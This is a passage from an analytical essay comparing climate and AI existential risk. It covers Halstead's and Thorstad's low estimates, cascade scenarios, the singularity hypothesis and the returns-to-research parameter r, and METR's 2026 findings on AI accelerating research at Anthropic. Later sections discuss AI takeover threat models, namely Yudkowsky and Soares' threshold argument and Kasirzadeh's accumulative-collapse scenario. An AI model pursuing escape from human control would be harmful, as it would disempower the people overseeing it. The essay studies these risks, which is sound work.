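When Halstead asked for a concrete example, Futerman sketched a scenario in which countries adapt to warming with defences that need constant upkeep, and farming becomes concentrated in the regions where it still does well. A disaster hits one of those regions. Governments move money from maintenance to emergency relief, then to controlling unrest, and the defences start to fail. An engineered pandemic coincides with a major drought. India's government falls after famine and rebellion, another large economy defaults on its debts, and a dispute between India and China over a river ends with the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Futerman called the scenario incomplete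 and probably not the most plausible, but he thought there were thousands like it.

Others share his concern. SJ Beard, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers should study how environmental, food supply and political failures could worsen one another. Luke Kemp's paper "Climate Endgame" makes a similar argument.

Halstead replied that he had already examined food, drought, conflict and economic damage at length, and that his conclusion would hold even if these factors acted together. He added that deaths from weather disasters have fallen enormously over the past century, so if disasters tended to set off cascades, we should have expected one in the 1920s.

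That history is evidence against the idea that modern societies are generally fragile, but examining each harm separately does not show how likely the harms are to occur together. Suppose a country collapses only if it suffers three shocks in the same decade, each with a 10 per cent chance. If the shocks are independent, the risk is 0.1 per cent. If the first raises the chance of the second to 50 per cent, and those two raise the chance of the third to 50 per cent, the risk is 2.5 per cent, or twenty-five times as high. Neither Futerman's story nor Halstead's argument shows whether real shocks are this closely linked.

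Another critic argued that a model can't be used to estimate how likely something is if the model excludes it. The sector models leave out wars, mass migration and failed states, so a result of 5 per cent is not evidence that these won't happen. The critic stressed that this was no reason to think collapse likely. Halstead replies that the models used to be weak because researchers knew little about very high warming, but that such warming now looks unlikely and many studies cover the levels below it. This addresses the shortage of data on high temperatures, but not the omission of wars, mass migration and failed states from the models.

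A book chapter, *Existential Change*, criticises researchers who replace the question of existential risk with an easier one, such as whether climate change will make the Earth uninhabitable. This criticism applies to Halstead's estimates of direct risk, but not to his war model, in which he tries to answer the original question.

Futerman also thinks that simple models are better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out, because one credible route to collapse establishes a danger, while a claim of safety has to cover every route. A comment on *Climate change*, about an assessment by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, raises a similar doubt about appeals to the IPCC. The IPCC says that its estimate of how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet is robust to unknown factors, but that covers only one part of the problem and doesn't by itself support a very low estimate of existential risk.

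Halstead replies that other dangers could cascade too, so if hidden interactions raise the risk from climate change, they should also raise the risk from engineered weapons and AI. In *Climate change and longtermism*, his online summary, he adds that larger direct risks should usually have larger indirect effects. This is a reasonable defence of how he ranks the world's problems, but a weaker one of the 1 in 100,000 figure, since the risk from climate change could be much higher than that and still rank below the others. A danger with almost no chance of killing everyone directly can also destabilise many countries.

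Researchers have similarly disagreed about how much attention to give extreme warming. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie (2022) complained that climate research already relied too heavily on implausibly high emissions scenarios. Kemp and colleagues replied that such risks were still neglected, and that extreme climate change covers much more than the highest scenario. Current projections of 2.7 to 2.8°C of warming support Burgess and colleagues on emissions, but they don't show how badly societies would cope with it.

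### The actuaries' warning

In their 2025 report *Planetary Solvency*, Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter projected that climate change could halve world GDP as soon as 2070 without sharp cuts in emissions, according to Inside Climate News' *An Economist's Dire Forecast*. They thought more than 4 billion people could die and states could fail if warming reached 3°C or more by 2050.

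Timothy Lenton, the climate scientist who warned in 2019 of a global cascade, co-wrote the report. In the interview *Climate Disruption to Lose Trillions*, he says its figures differ from earlier ones partly because some early forecasts assumed that climate change could affect only outdoor work, such as farming and opencast mining. That is a good objection to those forecasts, but not to Takakura's model, which also includes power stations, flooded property and the health of workers.

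The worst scenario also requires warming to rise from 1.3°C in 2024 to 3°C in 2050. That is about 0.65°C per decade, more than three times the average pace expected under current policies. Tipping points might speed up warming, but the carbon feedbacks that scientists have measured are much too small to triple its pace.

A 50 per cent loss of GDP could mean half of what the economy would otherwise have produced, or half of today's output. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year from 2025, it would be 2.4 times as large by 2070, and losing half of that would still leave it about 20 per cent larger than today. A fall to half of today's output would be far more dangerous. Actuaries are right to ask whether a system could survive a very bad outcome, because the average loss is a poor guide to the risk of collapse. But a scenario of 4 billion deaths needs evidence for each step leading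 to it, just as Halstead's low estimate does.

### Ord's one in a thousand

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get the direct risk above that level.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, used Halstead's report to challenge Ord in a series of blog posts called "Exaggerating the risks". He began with climate change because it is one of the easier existential risks to study, and because Ord's widely cited figure seemed much too high. In October 2025, on the podcast Into AI Safety, he named climate change as one of the three most exaggerated existential risks. He doesn't think it is an existential risk, but he called it "very bad" and said that people should still work to prevent it.

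Thorstad argues in part that species are hard to wipe out. In *#18 David Thorstad*, he told bioethics podcast hosts Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert that many species survive for millions of years. A species that lasts a million years on average has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out in any given century. Ord's figure for climate change alone is ten times that. The extinction rate for species is a useful starting point, but no earlier species burned fossil fuels or built nuclear weapons.

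Thorstad concludes from the climate case that estimates of existential risk can be too high by several orders of magnitude, and that the evidence behind them is sometimes very thin. He also describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which people who find that one risk is small become more confident in risks that are harder to check. If someone gives each of ten possible causes of extinction a 1 per cent chance and then finds that seven are negligible, the total should fall from about 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. To keep it at 10 per cent, they would have to raise their estimates for the other three without any new evidence. Pierson suggested that it still makes sense to focus on whatever nobody has ruled out. Thorstad agreed that most of the remaining risk must lie there, but he thinks the total should be much lower.

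He is also wary of averaging experts' guesses. If nine people put a risk at one in a million and the tenth says 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher than the estimate nine of them gave. Thin evidence gives us reason to doubt Ord's figure, but it can undermine low estimates as well, so it doesn't show that the true risk is 1 in 100,000.

Readers of the series raised several objections. One complained that Thorstad had only weighed Ord against Halstead, two writers from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. This reader wanted him to use the work of mainstream climate researchers, whom they considered more worried. Thorstad replied that Ord was only his first case study, and he asked another reader to recommend work on worst-case warming. He was pleased that a leading journal had published "Climate Endgame", and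 said he was quite concerned about worst cases but thought extinction very unlikely even then.

The complaint about his narrow choice of sources is fair, but it doesn't justify Ord's estimate. Halstead draws heavily on mainstream climate science, and even very bleak research from outside the movement doesn't predict extinction. Richards and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 8 to 12°C of warming could starve about 6 billion people by 2100. That would be the worst disaster in history, but many people would survive, and warming that high is far above current projections.

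Another reader defended Ord, saying he was making a rough judgment, not modelling scenarios as Halstead did. That makes his estimate easier to excuse, but it also gives us less reason to rely on it. Ord later published an update, *The Precipice Revisited*, where commenters disagreed about whether a recent run of very hot years was a bad sign. One replied that the heat was still within the range climate models predict. A few hot years are weak evidence about extinction either way.

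The most serious objection is that civilization could collapse and never recover, which would also count as an existential catastrophe. Survivors might be unable to restart industry, for example, if earlier generations had used up the coal that was easy to reach. Thorstad's claim that climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone doesn't cover this case, and he acknowledges that existential risk is more complicated than extinction.

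Halstead accepts that extreme warming would make recovery from a collapse harder, but thinks the levels now likely would not be a large barrier. When Futerman asked for his evidence, he pointed to his review of climate impacts and to economic models that estimate the damage from 4°C of warming at about 5 per cent of GDP. Those models describe a world with trade, electricity and working governments, and survivors of a collapse might have none of these. They would have to farm in a hotter climate without the irrigation, imported food and air conditioning that keep the estimated damage low. The evidence against Ord's figure is therefore strong for extinction but much weaker for a collapse without recovery.

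## Whether the same tests apply to sudden jumps in AI

People who worry about AI often borrow the idea of a tipping point from climate change. Isabel Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, observes that both debates centre on a point of no return. For AI, this is when systems start to improve themselves and progress speeds up sharply. She suspects that climate change and AI safety are now mainly political problems, because technical fixes exist but governments lack the will to adopt them. She also thinks people understand the effects of advanced AI less well than those of warming.

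In *An audacious singularity analogy*, David Wood (2025) argues that most people will not give up dirty energy for the common good, but will happily switch once clean energy costs less. AI developers might likewise abandon today's opaque systems if safer kinds of AI, which don't pursue goals of their own, offered the same benefits. Wood admits that this is too simple, since powerful interests would resist and it is hard to draw the line between safe and unsafe AI. Another difficulty is that solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, while an AI that cannot act on its own may be unable to do much of the work that makes the dangerous kind valuable.

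Neither comparison tests whether AI research has a tipping point. That depends on whether each improvement in AI causes enough further improvement to keep progress accelerating.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

David Thorstad, who thinks the climate case shows how inflated estimates of existential risk can be, has also examined the singularity hypothesis about AI. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he breaks it into three parts: a quantity, usually the general intelligence of AI systems; the claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate as the systems improve themselves; and the claim that the growth will last until it causes a discontinuity in human history, after which machines far more intelligent than people decide what happens. Forecasters more often use "discontinuity" for a jump in AI capability far larger than expected from the earlier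 trend. Smooth acceleration could therefore cause a discontinuity in Thorstad's sense without causing one in the forecasters' sense.

He grants that AI may reach human-level intelligence and objects only to the growth that is supposed to follow. Something that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow for most versions of the hypothesis. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Growth of this kind tends to slow before it becomes infinite. A 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite in 2026, and it is now a little over 8 billion.

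Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas get harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more money and labour into the research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems and not in who works on them.

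A single bottleneck could also slow AI progress. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole computation runs only ten times faster. Hardware has physical limits too, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. The number of transistors on a chip grew 33 million-fold in fifty years, but computers' intelligence did not grow in proportion. In chess, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance.

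Thorstad finds the main philosophical defences too weak to overcome these doubts. David Chalmers argues that a more intelligent system will be proportionately better at designing its successor, citing the fact that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that the growth would last. Bostrom describes several ways progress might come easily, such as training AI on much more text. Thorstad finds some of them plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough.

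Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author answer criticisms like these in *Rebooting the singularity*. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. This is a good reply on safety, because AI systems could be dangerous well before they reach the level Chalmers imagined, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Davidson and his co-author also defend the strong version, using a model of the conditions under which AI research would speed itself up.

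### When AI research would accelerate itself

Models of this kind rely on the return to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software is twice as efficient when it needs half the computing power to reach the same capability. As *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains, r is 1 if doubling the research input doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

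Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the speed of research. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before. But the AI does that work 2^r times as fast, because its software has improved in the meantime. So each doubling takes

2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

times as long as the last. With r = 1.2, that is about 0.87. The doublings come faster and faster, and infinitely many of them fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first. If the first took six months, the whole series would end in under four years. In reality r would fall as the software approached its limits, but a great deal could happen first. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last, and the eleventh takes eight times as long as the first.

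The dividing line for r is 1, as it is for the feedback gain in the climate formula, but a value below 1 is much less reassuring for AI than for the climate. A climate gain of 0.7 limits total warming to 3.3 times the initial amount, whereas software with an r of 0.7 keeps improving, only more slowly, and could still pass any given level of capability.

The model also weakens Thorstad's point about ideas getting harder to find. With r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency requires about 1.8 times as much research as the previous one, so research productivity falls steadily. Growth still accelerates, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the speed of research. The acceleration stops only if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Thorstad knows that many defenders build falling productivity into their models, and replies that even a slow decline compounds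 over many cycles. But this example already includes that compounding, and whether the hypothesis still holds depends on the size of r.

The assumption that doubling efficiency doubles research is easier to challenge. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but a reader of *Rebooting the singularity* objected that identical copies would share the same blind spots. Davidson's co-author replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept less talented people. If the reader is right, r would have to be somewhat above 1 for growth to accelerate.

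### Estimates of r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop that assumption. They multiply r by two numbers, one for how much AI capabilities rise as software improves and one for how much research effort rises as capabilities improve. Progress becomes self-sustaining if the product exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiled from many tests. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on this index by about 4.5 points, so progress would be self-sustaining if each point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. At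 that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by about 50 per cent, short of the 100 per cent required. They conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

This calculation also addresses Thorstad's point about linear gains. He is right that the index rises roughly linearly as computing power grows exponentially, but research can still accelerate if each additional point on the index raises productivity enough.

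But the conclusion depends on how fast software efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of that rate, and one of them reverses the result. The table keeps their other figures fixed.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per point | Product if the gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.59 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | 0.67 |
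| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.23 |

The table would instead overstate r if total research effort were growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Older estimates are inconclusive. *Rebooting the singularity* draws on one with a corrected 90 per cent confidence interval of 0.82 to 2.42. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses computer chess, partly because few kinds of software have such regular records of progress, but chess programs may be a poor guide to research on language models.

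It is also unclear whether a bottleneck would stop AI from speeding up its own development. New ideas need testing, which takes computing power, and more AI researchers do not create more chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the software until there is little left to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. In a July note for METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote that the evidence for any of these limits was not overwhelming,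 and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

METR has since studied this inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

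METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. That share of the extra 0.9 implies that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent under even their most aggressive model. They now expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

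The effect on individual researchers must be larger than 1.7, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI does not speed up in the same way. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. If the extra progress comes only from better software, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If experiments depend equally on labour and computing power, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to perhaps ten times, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold gain, but such reports can mislead. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now produce eight times as many lines of code, but that this almost certainly overstates their real gain.

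Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping its competitors. METR adds that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations.

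Even if the doubling is real, it does not show that r is above 1. Handing research over to AI could speed up progress for a while at any value of r, just as hiring many more people would. Better evidence would be a rate of progress that keeps rising without faster growth in chips or staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is a problem for anyone who expected such limits to take effect by now. But Thorstad's claim is about growth over many orders of magnitude, which one fast year cannot test.

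### Danger without a sudden jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think AI will probably cross a critical threshold. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the book's website, they compare this to a nuclear reaction. Adding a little uranium can raise the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above one, which turns a reaction that would have died out into a runaway reaction. They also point out that human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts.

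But they write that their argument about extinction does not depend on thresholds. It requires only that AI keep improving, quickly or slowly, until it surpasses people. A threshold matters to them because it would leave less time to react.

Slow growth can lead to the same outcome, as an r below 1 also implies, but having more time to react could change that outcome. People can move cities if an ice sheet takes a thousand years to melt, and they could test and correct AI systems that improve over decades. Without the threshold, the argument also depends more on the claim that people will fail to control machines more capable than themselves, and estimates of r are not evidence for or against that claim.

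Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. Most writers imagine the decisive type, in which a very powerful system suddenly destroys or overpowers humanity. In the accumulative type, which does not require superhuman AI, many smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it never recovers. Kasirzadeh compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each do little damage but together can change the climate irreversibly.

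Her main example is set in 2040, when several problems make one another harder to manage. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

Kasirzadeh's scenario resembles Gideon Futerman's picture of a climate collapse and has the same gap. She shows how the harms could reinforce one another, but not how likely they are to do so or why survivors could never rebuild. She presents the scenario as a thought experiment, so it doesn't have to establish either point. It does mean that rejecting the singularity hypothesis is not enough to show that AI is safe.

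### How far the climate tests carry over

John Halstead could check fears of a runaway greenhouse against physical models and against periods when the Earth was far hotter than today. Fears of sudden jumps in AI can't be checked in either way. The closest substitute for a physical model is r, the returns to research effort, which researchers estimate from the work of human scientists and then apply to machines. The closest historical comparison is the evolution of the human brain, a single case that nobody fully understands. Halstead could also put an upper bound on the danger by estimating how much fossil fuel people could burn. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on software that would keep AI below a dangerous level.

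Climate and AI forecasts have also gone wrong in different directions. Climate researchers once relied heavily on very high emissions scenarios that now look unlikely. In AI, the recent speed-up surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of Lifland and colleagues, had put the chance that AI able to replace all human researchers would arrive before 2029 at 50 per cent. METR's report then helped to move the group's forecasts to 2027.

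Their surprise is a reason to distrust confident predictions that AI progress will soon slow down. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, which requires further steps, as it does after a climate tipping point. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

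Halstead ranks AI far above climate change as a threat to humanity's future, while Thorstad thinks people exaggerate both threats. In 2024, Thorstad wrote that it "should be uncontroversial" that the singularity hypothesis is false, a claim that is hard to defend after the findings of 2026. His demand for evidence at every later step is still reasonable. But someone could accept most of his doubts and keep Halstead's ranking. Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at 1 in 10 over the next century. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, ten times Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk from climate change.
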